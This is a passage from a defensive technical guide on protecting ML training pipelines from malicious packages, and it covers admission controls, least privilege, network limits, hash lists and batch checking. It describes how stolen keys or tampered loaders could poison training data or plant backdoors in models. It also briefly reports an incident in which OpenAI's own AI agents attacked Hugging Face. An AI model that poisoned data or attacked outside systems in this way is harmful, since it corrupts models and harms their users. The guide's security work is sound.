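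The first explanation therefore seems right for the mass attacks in the table, but the second could be true of targeted attacks that nobody has found. A team should expect credential theft, which has happened repeatedly. The record does not provide a useful estimate of how often attackers poison models, and the "no" in every row does not mean the rate is zero.

The technical gap between the recorded thefts and the poisoning experiments is small. The two LiteLLM attacks and the agent-framework attack put code into every Python process that started in an affected environment. If one of those processes trained a model, the malicious code could reach the training batches and model weights, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's corrupted loss function needed no more access than that. No public case shows an attacker using such access to corrupt a model.

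### From a stolen key to altered training data

An attacker who steals a storage key with write access to the training data can change that data without running malicious code in the training process. Suppose the example pipeline keeps its dataset in cloud storage, and the key is in an environment variable on the training machine. The malware copies the key as soon as Python starts. The attacker then uses it from another computer to download the dataset, switches the labels on 200 fraud reports, and uploads the altered file under the same name, so the bank's next training run reads it.

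The attacker could still get in weeks after the bank's engineers removed the malicious package, if the engineers hadn't also replaced the key. The storage service's log, if the bank keeps one, would show a change by an account that regularly makes changes, though the IP address might look unusual. Comparing the file with an earlier hash would reveal the change, provided the bank had kept that hash somewhere the stolen key can't reach.

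The logins that elementary-data's malware looked for could let an attacker alter training data before the bank computes its first hash. Training data often start as the result of a database query, so if an attacker has already changed the database, the bank's collection script copies the altered records. The dbt connection files may be particularly useful for this, since dbt creates and replaces tables and so normally needs write permission.

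An attacker who steals a Hugging Face token with write access can replace a published model or dataset, and every team that downloads the latest version, including those at other organisations, gets the altered one. The agent-framework malware collected Hugging Face tokens, but the reports don't show that anyone used them to alter models or datasets.

A stolen key isn't always enough to poison a dataset. Some keys give only read access, some expire quickly, and some work only from the company's own network. The attacker also has to find the right file and change it before training starts. In a small number of cases in October, the attacker listed the victim's users, roles and access keys, which would help them work out what a stolen account could reach. This doesn't reveal what the attacker intended, because someone planning to poison a dataset or run up the victim's AI bill might begin the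 same way.

Besides taking stored keys, the agent-framework malware requested new tokens from Microsoft's cloud service and GitHub in the name of the infected machine. StepSecurity found no confirmation that any of these requests succeeded, but warned that replacing stored passwords would not cancel tokens already issued. If a training machine can obtain a token that lets it write to the dataset, malware on that machine may be able to obtain one too, even if the bank has never saved a password there.

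## Deciding which tools and versions to admit

In all six recorded attacks, victims got the malicious package through a routine installation. A team can avoid many such packages by controlling what its machines install and when. It removes the tools it doesn't need, pins the versions of the rest, and installs them from a server it controls. It also waits before adopting new releases, checks where each one came from, scans it, and records what it approved.

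### Removing tools and fixing versions

A package can't harm a team that never installs it. When attackers published a malicious version of mistralai in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because its code contacts Mistral's service directly over the web instead of through that package. In the example pipeline, if the bank can release its model in the format the training framework saves it in, it can remove the model converter and the 15 packages the converter needs. That reduces the number of packages from 160 to 144 and the kinds of write access from 20 to 18.

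For the tools that remain, the team creates a *lock file*, which lists every package, including indirect dependencies, with its exact version and hash. The installer hashes each file it downloads and rejects any that doesn't match the lock file. Teams often use `pip freeze` for this, but PyPI warns that the command's output isn't a lock file because it contains versions without hashes.

A version number alone is a weak pin because one release can contain several files, such as separate builds for Windows and Linux, and its publisher may add more later. An attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases older than 14 days. The rule wouldn't have stopped any of the six recorded attacks, which used new versions or a new package name. It also still allows files to be added during a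 release's first two weeks, whereas a lock file with hashes rejects an added file at any time.

Tools used in CI pipelines also need to be pinned. Publishers can move version labels on GitHub, as the attackers did with Trivy's, so PyPI recommends that workflows refer to the hash of a specific commit (a saved state of the code). Docker image labels can move too, so images also need to be pinned by hash. In March, users of LiteLLM's official image were safe because, according to LiteLLM, the image pins its dependencies. In October, the official image was itself malicious, and Help Net Security lists `latest` and `main-stable` among the labels that pointed to it.

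With a lock file, the bank chooses new versions only when it updates the file. If it had done so once in October, at a random time, its chance of choosing the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have been about 0.2%, compared with 7% if it had installed the newest version every day. But if an engineer had updated the lock file at noon UTC on 21 October, the update would have recorded the malicious file's hash. Every later check would have passed, because the check only confirms that a file matches its recorded hash.

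### Installing from an internal index

An *internal index* is a package server that the team runs. The team sets its installers to use this server and blocks direct access to PyPI, so that notebooks and coding agents also get their packages from the internal server. If a coding agent requests a made-up package name, it gets an error, even if an attacker has registered that name on PyPI.

Pip should use only the internal index. Letting it search an extra index as well recreates the weakness behind the torchtriton attack, in which pip installed the PyPI copy of a package that PyTorch hosted elsewhere. The team should also reserve the names of packages that come from other registries, so that the internal index never looks for them on PyPI.

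Some internal indexes automatically copy any package that somebody requests. This gives the team a log and one place to block a bad package, but nobody decides whether to admit each package. An automatic copy can also prolong an attack. If the bank's index had copied LiteLLM 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October, the bank's machines could have kept installing it after PyPI blocked it at 13:23.

The index is safer if it contains only approved packages, but someone then has to review each request. The index also becomes an attractive target, because anyone who can replace a file there may reach every training machine. A lock file kept in a separate system would expose the replacement.

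### Waiting before adopting a new release

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a *dependency cooldown*, makes the installer ignore files uploaded within the last few days. Both pip and uv have a setting for it. PyPI recommends applying the setting to the whole machine, which should also cover most packages that people install from notebooks.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 was reportedly on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. With a seven-day wait, the bank couldn't have installed it before 11:39 on 28 October, nearly seven days after PyPI blocked it. Seven days would also have been enough in the other five recorded attacks. A three-day wait, which PyPI uses as an example, might not have been enough, because the malicious torchtriton package was available for up to five days.

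A 30-day waiting period would not have kept out the XZ Utils backdoor. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor on 24 February 2024. The software engineer Andres Freund reported it 34 days later, on 29 March, after investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. A team that waited seven days could have installed version 5.6.0 on 2 March, and a team that waited 30 days could have installed it on 25 March, four days before Freund's report.

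Most Linux users were safe because the backdoor had reached mainly test versions and fast-moving editions of Linux, and the stable editions hadn't yet adopted the new release. A team that uses a stable edition on its training machines therefore waits much longer before adopting new operating system software, without any extra work.

A waiting period helps only if somebody finds the problem before the period ends. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), several security companies spotted LiteLLM 1.107.0 within six minutes of its release. LiteLLM itself learned of the problem more than an hour later, shortly before 13:00 UTC (Jensen and Wang, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, 2026). The company then had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images.

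If everyone waited, fewer users would run new releases early enough to report problems. The March malware was discovered because it crashed a researcher's computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Security companies would still scan new releases, so waiting would keep much of its value. But their scanners mostly look for behavior such as password theft and hidden downloads. A data loader that occasionally switched a label would do neither, so a week might pass without anyone noticing.

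Waiting also delays security fixes. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in its proxy, the server version of the software, that could let outsiders reach the proxy's database. Penligent reports that the security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the warning had spread widely. If the fix had come out with the warning, a team that waits seven days to install new versions would have stayed exposed for about 132 hours after those attempts began. The exposure may have been shorter, because LiteLLM released the fix before the warning.

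Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents make such delays more dangerous, because attackers can use a published fix to work out an attack. LiteLLM therefore plans to distribute its most urgent fixes privately before publishing them. Users without access to the private registry will receive these fixes only when attackers can also study them.

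A fixed wait for every package is therefore a poor rule. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. The bank could do the same, but only when a published warning from a trusted source identifies the flaw and the fixed version. If labeling a release urgent were enough to skip the wait, attackers would label theirs urgent. How quickly a flaw needs fixing also depends on where the tool runs. A flaw in a proxy exposed to the internet needs a quick fix, while one in a plotting library on an isolated training machine can usually wait a week.

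### Signatures, attestations and trusted publishing

To check a signature, the team needs the right public key. *Verify Docker Image Signature*, a set of instructions in LiteLLM's release notes, explains how to download the key from either a fixed commit or a version label. The label is easier to read, but its safety depends on rules that stop people from moving labels. An attacker with an owner's access may be able to switch those rules off, so the fixed commit is safer.

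An attestation adds information about the build, such as the repository and the automated workflow that produced the file. The team has to decide in advance which repository and workflow to expect, and reject any release that doesn't match. Otherwise, a genuine attestation from the wrong project would pass.

On PyPI, attestations are linked to *trusted publishing*, which replaces a project's long-lived upload token. The project tells PyPI which workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, the service hosting it confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived token. An attacker who later breaks into the pipeline won't find a long-lived token to steal, and users can notice if a new release didn't come through the usual workflow.

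### Why LiteLLM's new pipeline still published malware

The two attacks on LiteLLM show what trusted publishing can and can't prevent. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes for the March attack: LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to a fixed version, kept its publishing credentials in environment variables, and ran every step of its pipeline in the same environment. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

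The company replaced its credentials and pinned its GitHub Actions. It planned to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, adopt trusted publishing, sign its Docker images and wait before adopting new versions of its own dependencies. By 30 March it had announced a new pipeline with several of these protections. They addressed the March attack well, because a compromised scanner would no longer have run in the same environment as a long-lived PyPI token.

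In October the attacker didn't need a PyPI token because, according to Jensen and Wang, they had a GitHub token from the account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The owner had already passed two-factor authentication when the token was created, so GitHub didn't require it again before sensitive changes. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release repository approved, but failed because only a few people could approve one. They then used the token to switch off that restriction and make the change.

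LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rules that week, which made the attack easier, but Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could probably have used the owner's token to remove the rules anyway. Once the attacker controlled the workflow, trusted publishing worked as designed, so PyPI recognised the workflow and accepted the malicious package.

Trusted publishing therefore protects against a stolen upload token, but it relies on everyone who can change the workflow. Projects should use it, and teams should prefer packages that do, but it can't replace the wait. Software should also compare the repository name in the build record with the expected one, since people can easily miss an extra hyphen like the one in October.

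LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and announced on 15 November that it had stopped using a stored key. Its pipeline now relies on *keyless signing*, which normally uses a temporary key for each signature. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but it wouldn't have prevented the October attack, in which the real pipeline signed the malicious release. LiteLLM also announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version. Such versions usually receive fixes without new features, so they could suit teams that want to update less often.

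### Scanning the package

Vulnerability scanners compare the installed versions with a list of known flaws. They are useful for deciding which old packages to replace, but they can't flag a new malicious release until somebody adds it to the list. Malware scanners examine the code itself and can find new attacks, as security companies did with LiteLLM 1.107.0. But they are better at detecting familiar types of malware, and all five scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tested failed to flag the extension that corrupted training.

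The team can also compare a package with its public source code. ITPro reports that LiteLLM's March packages contained malicious code that was not in its GitHub repository, and IT-Administrator reports the same of the October release. This check works best for packages written entirely in Python. If a package contains machine code, the team has to build its own copy from source, and the two copies can differ because of harmless variations in the build.

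A simpler check is to flag any package that adds a file Python runs at start-up. This would have caught LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, but not 1.82.7, which didn't add one. Legitimate tools such as Coverage.py also add these files, so a person has to review the results. The reviewer should unpack the package without installing it. TecnoAndroid notes that starting Python or pip to inspect an installation of 1.107.0 would have been enough to run the malware.

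The scanner itself has to go through the same admission steps. The attackers who compromised Trivy in March compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, four days later. Help Net Security reports that Aqua, the company behind Trivy, had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack, but not all at once. The attackers may have used an old token that was still valid to steal the new credentials. A team should pin its scanner by hash and apply the usual wait to new versions, but update the scanner's list of known flaws every day.

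### How the controls would have worked against past attacks

The table estimates whether each control, used alone, would have kept the malicious package out. It assumes that the team had pinned an older, clean version before the attack and that its internal index copied new PyPI versions automatically.

| Incident | Older version pinned by hash | Internal index | Seven-day wait | Signature or attestation | Comparison with source |
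|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if the team had reserved the name | Yes | No, PyPI had no attestations yet | Probably |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Only for the later releases | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No, the project had no attestations to compare | Yes |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No, the real pipeline published it | Unclear |
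| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the check compared source repositories | Yes |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No, a maintainer signed it | Possibly |

Pinning an older version has the best results, but only because the team wouldn't have updated during the attack. The team will eventually have to update, since old versions accumulate known flaws. Pinning can be combined with a waiting period, which applies when the team chooses a new version. The pin then keeps that version in place until the next update.

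Comparing the XZ Utils release with its source might have helped reveal the backdoor, because the script that activated it was in the downloadable archive but not in the public repository. However, such archives often contained extra build files, so a reviewer might have ignored the difference.

The table includes only attacks that eventually came to light, so it doesn't give a success rate for each control. A control that catches these attacks might do much worse against one that nobody has found. The wait looks especially good because people discovered most of these packages quickly.

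### Recording what was admitted

A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software. OWASP recommends extending it for AI to cover models, datasets, their origins and their hashes. Many companies make the list only for software they release, which would leave out most of the bank's ten tools. The bank also needs a list for its development environment that includes the notebook server and the scanner.

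The record for each package should contain its version, hash, source and admission date, and the name of the person who approved it. Each training run should point to the exact list of packages installed at the time. If the bank learns that a data loader was malicious, it can then quickly find the affected runs and the models they produced.

A record of versions would have been particularly useful after the March attack on LiteLLM, when accounts differed on how long the malicious packages were available. A team with a complete record could have searched directly for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, regardless of when they were installed.

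As with the inventory, the bank should generate the list from the running environment. Even then, malware running under an account with write access to the list could alter it. OWASP also warns that false or incomplete records limit how well this kind of control works.

### What the standards ask for

In its supply-chain control, OWASP asks teams to record where data, models and software came from, verify hashes and signatures, assess suppliers and watch for newly discovered flaws. It also says that ordinary supply-chain management may not fully cover notebooks and MLOps platforms. Its advice is more detailed for models than for tools. For example, it suggests running a model from a less trusted source in isolation and watching its network activity. A team could do the same with a new data loader, and also compare the loader's output with its input records.

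SP 800-218A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, adapts NIST's general guidance on secure software development to AI models. It recommends protecting training data and weights from unauthorised changes, and checking data for poisoning and tampering before use. It also recommends securing development tools, but only in general terms, so a developer could follow that advice without testing whether the training framework calculates the loss correctly.

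Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, is more precise about how software is built. It has three main build levels:

- Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps.

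Level 3 also forbids one build from tampering with a cache that another build uses, which is how the Ultralytics attack began. It would have helped less against LiteLLM's October attack, because a Level 3 service could have produced an accurate, signed record of a build from the wrong repository, and users would still have had to notice the repository's name. Level 3 also applies to one package at a time, so a Level 3 package can depend on packages with no build record.

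SLSA's build levels don't assess what the software does. If a maintainer added a corrupted loss function to a framework's official source code, the resulting package could still reach Level 3 with an accurate record of where it came from, and it would corrupt the models trained with that function.

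## Limiting what an admitted tool can touch

Admission checks will sometimes fail, and a team may not find out for weeks. The bank should assume that one of its ten tools is already malicious, without knowing which, and limit the harm that any of them could do. The measures below are ordered roughly by how well they protect against poisoning. A team more worried about stolen credentials, which are far more common than poisoning in the public record, should start by restricting network access.

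### Separate accounts and read-only data

In the bank's first access table, one account gave all ten tools write access to both the training data and the weights, for 20 write permissions in total. Suppose the bank creates a separate account for each stage of the work and gives each account access only to the folders its stage uses. The installer, notebook server, scanner and coding agent lose all their write access. The cleaning library and the labelling tool can no longer write to the weights, and the model converter can no longer write to the data. The loader, framework and tracker share the training account and keep both permissions, so the total falls to nine.

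Three of those nine exist only because the training account can still write to the dataset. Training never needs to change its input, so the bank can make the data read-only during training with very little effort, which leaves six. The one complication is that many loaders save a converted copy of the dataset for later runs, and the training account must be able to write that copy. The bank can put it in a temporary folder and empty the folder after each run.

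Because the experiment tracker shares a process with the framework, it still has write access it doesn't need. The training script could instead write its measurements to a log file, which the tracker would read under its own account, bringing the total to five accounts. Moving the tracker to a new process under the same account would give weaker protection, because an operating system may let one program alter the memory of another that belongs to the same user.

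The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries recommend the same principle, *least privilege*, for all AI software. Under this principle, each piece of software gets only the permissions its task requires. For Google's Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson pass on the more specific advice to limit each service account (an account that automated jobs use) to one pipeline.

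Separate accounts don't help if a malicious tool gains administrator control of the machine, as Hawkins's team did through a start-up script. Preparing data on one machine and training on another gives better protection. The Australian guidance also advises running the systems that manage those machines on a separate network with its own logins, so that a password stolen from an engineer doesn't give access to the management systems.

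### Installing packages away from data and secrets

The bank can install its packages in a separate job that has no training data or credentials and can connect only to the internal index. The job saves the installed software as an image. Training machines start from that image and can't modify it or install anything else.

Malicious code that runs during installation then has nothing to steal or corrupt. Code that runs only when a program imports it, or when Python starts, is unaffected. LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have gone into the image with its start-up file and run as soon as training began. But because the image is read-only, malware in one tool can't rewrite another tool or add its own start-up file to later runs.

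The installer could still put altered code into the cleaning library while building the image. To detect this, a second job, under another account, can unpack the approved package files with different software and compare them with the files in the image. The coding agent can also affect training indirectly by writing code that the training machine later runs, so that machine should accept only code that a person has reviewed.

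### Blocking outbound connections

The example pipeline's training run needs the internet only to fetch the published language model. A separate job can download the model, check its hash and place it in a read-only folder, so the training machine's outside connections can be blocked. Malware on that machine could still find passwords, but it couldn't send them straight to an attacker or download more code. Blocking connections wouldn't stop a loader from switching labels or a corrupted loss function from training a backdoor, because neither needs a connection.

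Hawkins and Thompson repeat advice to remove external IP addresses from Vertex AI machines, but a machine without one may still reach the internet through a shared gateway. The bank should therefore test its block on internet access by trying to connect from the machine. If the block exempts all traffic to the cloud provider's storage service, malware may be able to upload data to a storage account that the attacker rents from the same provider. Google's VPC Service Controls, which Hawkins and Thompson also recommend, can restrict such transfers.

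An attacker can also get data out through internal services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its research environments after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It designed the new network restrictions so that a compromise of one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, but the same design should work against a malicious package, which is also untrusted code with access to an internal network. The bank's internal package index can connect to PyPI, so an attacker who controlled the index could relay data out through it. Training machines that start from a finished image do not need to contact the index, so the bank can block that connection too.

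Another approach is to limit how fast data can leave. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes such limits on the environments that hold its models' weights. The limits help prevent weight theft because the files are so large. At one megabit a second, a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight would take about 31 hours to copy. The bank's 20-megabyte dataset would take under three minutes, and a password almost no time. The bank therefore needs to control where data can go as well as how fast it leaves.

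Anthropic also allows only programs on an approved list to run on its staff's computers. A similar list at the bank would have to include Python, and a malicious package runs inside Python, so the list alone wouldn't stop it.

### Short-lived credentials

An attacker can use a stolen key only until it expires or is replaced. Hawkins and Thompson note that API keys (passwords that programs use) for the BigML platform never expire, so the customer has to replace them regularly. The platform also offers keys with narrower permissions. Many cloud services can issue tokens that expire after, say, an hour. The attacker behind the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 was testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after taking them, when a one-hour token would already have expired.

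A short token lifetime helps less while the malware is still running. A ten-hour training run that reads from cloud storage with a one-hour token has to keep renewing it, and any code in the same process may be able to renew it too. The token's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime. A read-only token lets malware copy the dataset but not relabel it.

The bank could go further and keep the storage credential out of the training process. A separate job with its own account would copy the dataset into a read-only folder before the run starts. The bank would also need to block access to the service that issues new tokens to cloud machines, or malware could request one.

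### A training area with its own checks

OWASP recommends keeping sensitive development data in separate areas, each open only to the people who need to work with that data directly. For example, engineers who prepare data and engineers who train the model would have different areas, and application engineers might read the training data but not change it. ISO 27002, a widely used catalogue of security measures, already includes separating development from production. OWASP considers this only partly sufficient for AI, where the sensitive data are usually in development. A company could follow that rule and still give everyone in development access to all the data there.

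A protected training area gives the bank a safe place to check data from less protected areas. Suppose a malicious cleaning library switches the labels on 200 fraud reports on Monday. On Tuesday an import job copies the cleaned file into the training area, checks it there and saves the approved copy. The checks might find the switched labels because the tampering happened before they ran. The library can't change the approved copy or the checking program because it has no access to the training area. If the bank had run the same checks in the preparation area, the library could have altered the file after they finished.

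OWASP makes this argument about *train data distortion*, which means adding noise to untrusted data, smoothing it or removing parts of it so that the model doesn't learn a trigger. The bank might delete the names of payment companies from its messages, for instance, but an attacker who can write to the file afterwards can put the trigger back. According to OWASP, if a team can't trust its engineering environment at all, distortion protects only against poisoning that happened outside it. If the team distorts the data inside a separate, trusted training area, distortion also protects against poisoning in the rest of the environment.

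The same reasoning applies to the import job. It can write to the approved copy, so the bank should keep it short and use as little outside code in it as possible.

Government guidance supports parts of this arrangement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends holding outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, testing it automatically, and moving it to internal systems only if it passes. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), this quarantine was one of the main additions to the guidance in March 2026. The advice as written wouldn't cover the bank's messages, because they come from its own archive. But outsiders wrote the library that cleans them, which seems reason enough to treat the cleaned file the same way.

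*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends storing incoming data in a signed database that accepts new entries but, where feasible, never overwrites old ones. The team verifies the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the whole database. This would catch edits made to the approved data between import and training. It would miss changes made by a cleaning library that could use the signing key to sign them, or by a loader after the check. The report also recommends securing training pipelines against tampering, but doesn't explain how.

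### The example pipeline's second access table

The table shows what each tool can do once the bank has made these changes. The cleaning library and the labelling tool write only to the preparation area, and the import job copies their results into the training area.

| Tool | Account | Stored training data | Weights | Connections outside its own area | Can alter what the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
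| Package installer | Installation | None | None | Internal index | No |
| Notebook server | Exploration | Read | Read | None | No |
| Cleaning library | Cleaning | Read and write | None | None | Yes, in files |
| Labelling tool | Labelling | Read and write | None | None | Yes, in files |
| Data loader | Training | Read | Read and write | None | Yes, in memory |
| Training framework | Training | Read | Read and write | None | Yes, in memory |
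| Experiment tracker | Tracking | None | Read | None | No |
| Vulnerability scanner | Code checks | None | None | List of known flaws | No |
| Coding agent | Coding | None | None | Its model provider, internal index | No |
| Model converter | Release | None | Read originals, write copies | None | No |

Only two tools can now write training data. The loader and the framework can still change it in memory, so four of the ten tools, instead of all ten, can alter what the model learns from. File permissions can't reduce that number further, and the bank has to check the batches themselves to catch a change in memory. Because the loader shares a process and an account with the framework, it can also write to the weights, which it doesn't need to do. Running the loader in a separate process under another account would remove that access, but it could still alter every batch it delivered.

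Counting only tools understates the remaining risk, because each of the four brings 15 other packages that run with the same access. In total, 64 of the bank's 160 packages can alter what the model learns from. The installer and the coding agent can still change software that handles the data, so their "no" entries depend on the bank checking the image and reviewing the code.

### Why confidential computing doesn't stop a malicious tool

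Encryption can protect data on a disk or a network, but a program normally has to decrypt the data before it can calculate anything. *Confidential computing* uses hardware to shield the data while the program runs. OWASP lists it as a way to hide training data and weights even from the engineers who build the model. A typical system works like this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, which the host's operating system and the cloud provider's staff can't read.
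2. It computes a hash of the software loaded into that area and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. This is a form of attestation.
3. A server belonging to the data's owner compares the hash with the expected value. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the data.
4. The software decrypts the data inside the protected area and begins training.

Large models train mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes that GPUs be authenticated in a similar way and that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. This would add protection if an attacker compromised the host machine or the storage system.

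A malicious loader, however, is part of the software inside the shield. If the bank computed the expected hash from an image that already contained the loader, the two hashes match and the server releases the key. The loader then receives the decrypted messages and can switch their labels as usual. The shield may also make the loader harder to detect, because security software on the host can't read the protected memory.

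The NSA recommends protected areas of this kind to keep sensitive information "protected and unaltered during computations". That is a reasonable aim against attacks from outside these areas, such as a compromised operating system that tries to rewrite a batch in memory. But the host still delivers the encrypted files and might withhold some or reorder them, so the software inside has to check what it receives. Confidential computing is therefore most useful to a team that trains on rented machines and doesn't fully trust the provider. For the bank, separate accounts and read-only data would protect better against a malicious package and cost much less.

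### The cost to researchers

These restrictions slow people down, and AI developers acknowledge this. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that the company built dedicated research environments to protect its weights and other secrets, but that researchers need enough access to work productively.

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. The company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly to strengthen these environments and partly to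 extend its monitoring. OpenAI gave no figure for the total cost. It was rebuilding a very large system while people were using it, so a bank with one project and ten tools should face far less disruption, especially if it separates the stages before work begins.

The bank could avoid some of the delay by running the full import checks once for each version of the dataset, then comparing only its hash before each training run. If the full checks take ten minutes and an engineer starts 12 runs a day, repeating them before every run would take two hours a day. Comparing the hash of a 20-megabyte file would take less than a second.

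Restrictions can leave a team less secure if engineers work around them. An engineer who can't install a plotting package in the training area might copy the dataset to a laptop and install it there. The laptop then has real customer messages, unreviewed software and an internet connection, and the bank's logs may not show that the data was copied. Forbidding such copies will achieve little if a request for a new package takes two weeks. The bank should track how long requests take and which packages engineers keep asking for.

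It can also provide an area where engineers experiment with made-up messages. The NSA suggests *data masking*, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones that keep the data's overall pattern. Engineers could install almost anything in this area, because a malicious package couldn't reach real messages or useful credentials from there. Only reviewed code would move to the training area, and any new package it needed would go through the usual admission checks. Made-up messages won't reproduce every odd spelling or formatting error in real ones, so engineers will sometimes need the real messages. They can work with those on the notebook server, which can read the data but can't change it or connect to the internet.

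## Checking the data and the training run

Even with separate accounts and read-only data, four of the bank's ten tools can alter what the model learns from, two of them in memory. The bank therefore needs to check whether the model learned from the approved messages and whether the training code ran as intended. It can use hashes for part of the first check, but not for the second.

### Signed lists of file hashes

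A hash list records the hash of every file in a dataset at one moment. An account that no development tool can use signs the list, and the bank stores it where those tools can't write. A list is useful only if the bank makes it before anyone tampers with the files, so the bank needs one at each point where data or weights pass from one tool to the next:

- the raw messages, hashed by the archive's own system and not by the collection script
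- the cleaned and labelled file, once the import job has checked it
- the converted copy, with text turned into numbers, if the loader saves one
- everything the training run will read, immediately before the run and again after it
- the saved weights, with their configuration and the files that turn text into numbers
- the converted model that the bank will release.

OWASP also recommends hashing each entry in a dataset. These hashes show which messages changed, while a hash of the whole file shows only that something did. Each entry's hash has to cover the message, its label and its number together, or a tool could switch the label without changing the hash.

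To avoid signing 100,000 hashes, the bank can arrange them in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes the record hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. A signature on the root covers every record. To prove later that one message was in the dataset, the bank needs only that message and 17 hashes, because 17 rounds of pairing reduce 100,000 hashes to one.

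These checks can't detect a change made in memory. If the loader switches the labels on 250 of the 100,000 messages after it reads the approved file, the file still matches its hash. The weights also match their recorded hashes, because the bank first hashed them after the model had trained on the switched labels.

### Comparing batches with a trusted copy

To find such changes, the bank has to check each batch just before training uses it, when the framework passes the messages to the model and the labels to the loss function. A few lines of code at that point copy the batch and send it to a *checker*, a separate program with its own account and its own read-only copy of the approved data. The checker looks up each record by its record number and compares the label and the text, which by then is a list of numbers. It needs its own software for turning text into numbers, because if it used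 the loader's, both could make the same malicious change.

The loader must also be unable to influence the checker. In the bank's second access table, the loader shares a process with the framework, so the loader could replace the copying code and send the checker clean records. To prevent this, the bank would have to move the loader to a separate process under another account. Even then, a malicious package inside the training process could send the checker one batch and train on another. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the loader but not about the framework.

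A loader could also leave out some fraud reports and deliver others twice, and every record it delivered would match. The checker should therefore know in advance which records belong in each batch. It can work this out if the order comes from the data, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* proposes. The seed for the order is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a number that lets a team run several experiments on the same data. The checker should choose r, because a malicious loader that chose r could try many values and keep the most damaging order.

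### How many records to check

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything. If the loader alters k of N records, each record the checker draws has a chance of 1 − k/N of being unaltered. The chance that n draws include at least one altered record is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With k = 250, N = 100,000 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. For a 99% chance, the checker would need to draw about 1,840 records. The formula allows the checker to draw the same record twice, and without repeats the chance is slightly higher.

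The 92% figure depends mainly on the checker recognising any alteration it sees. It also depends on the checker drawing records one at a time and at random, from the same pass through the data in which the loader altered them. The table shows what happens when these conditions change.

| What the loader alters | What the checker examines | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 250 records in one pass | 1,000 random records from that pass | 92% |
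| 50 records in one pass | 1,000 random records from that pass | 39% |
| 250 records in one pass | The same, but it recognises only half of the alterations | 71% |
| 250 records in one of three passes | 1,000 random records from all three passes | 57% |
| 250 records, packed into 8 batches | 31 whole batches, chosen at random | 8% |

Fifty altered records is a realistic number, because it was enough to plant a backdoor in one of the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. The last row shows the risk of saving whole batches, which some people may find easier than saving single records. Thirty-one batches contain almost 1,000 messages, but if the alterations are concentrated in a few batches, the checker will probably miss all of them. If the loader can predict which records will be checked, it could leave those unaltered, so the checker should choose them after the batch has arrived.

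The bank doesn't need to sample, because its whole dataset is only 20 megabytes and the checker can compare every record in every pass with little computation. Sampling is for teams whose data are too large for that. When every record is checked, detection no longer depends on whether an altered record happens to be in the sample, but the checker will still miss alterations it can't recognise.

### When honest batches also differ

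Random augmentation makes alterations much harder to recognise. If the bank starts replacing some words with synonyms during training, nearly every untampered record will differ from the trusted copy, so a difference will no longer show tampering. A checker that accepts anything the augmentation tool could have produced would miss some attacks. The malicious version of AugMix, for example, planted a backdoor using only images that the genuine tool could have produced.

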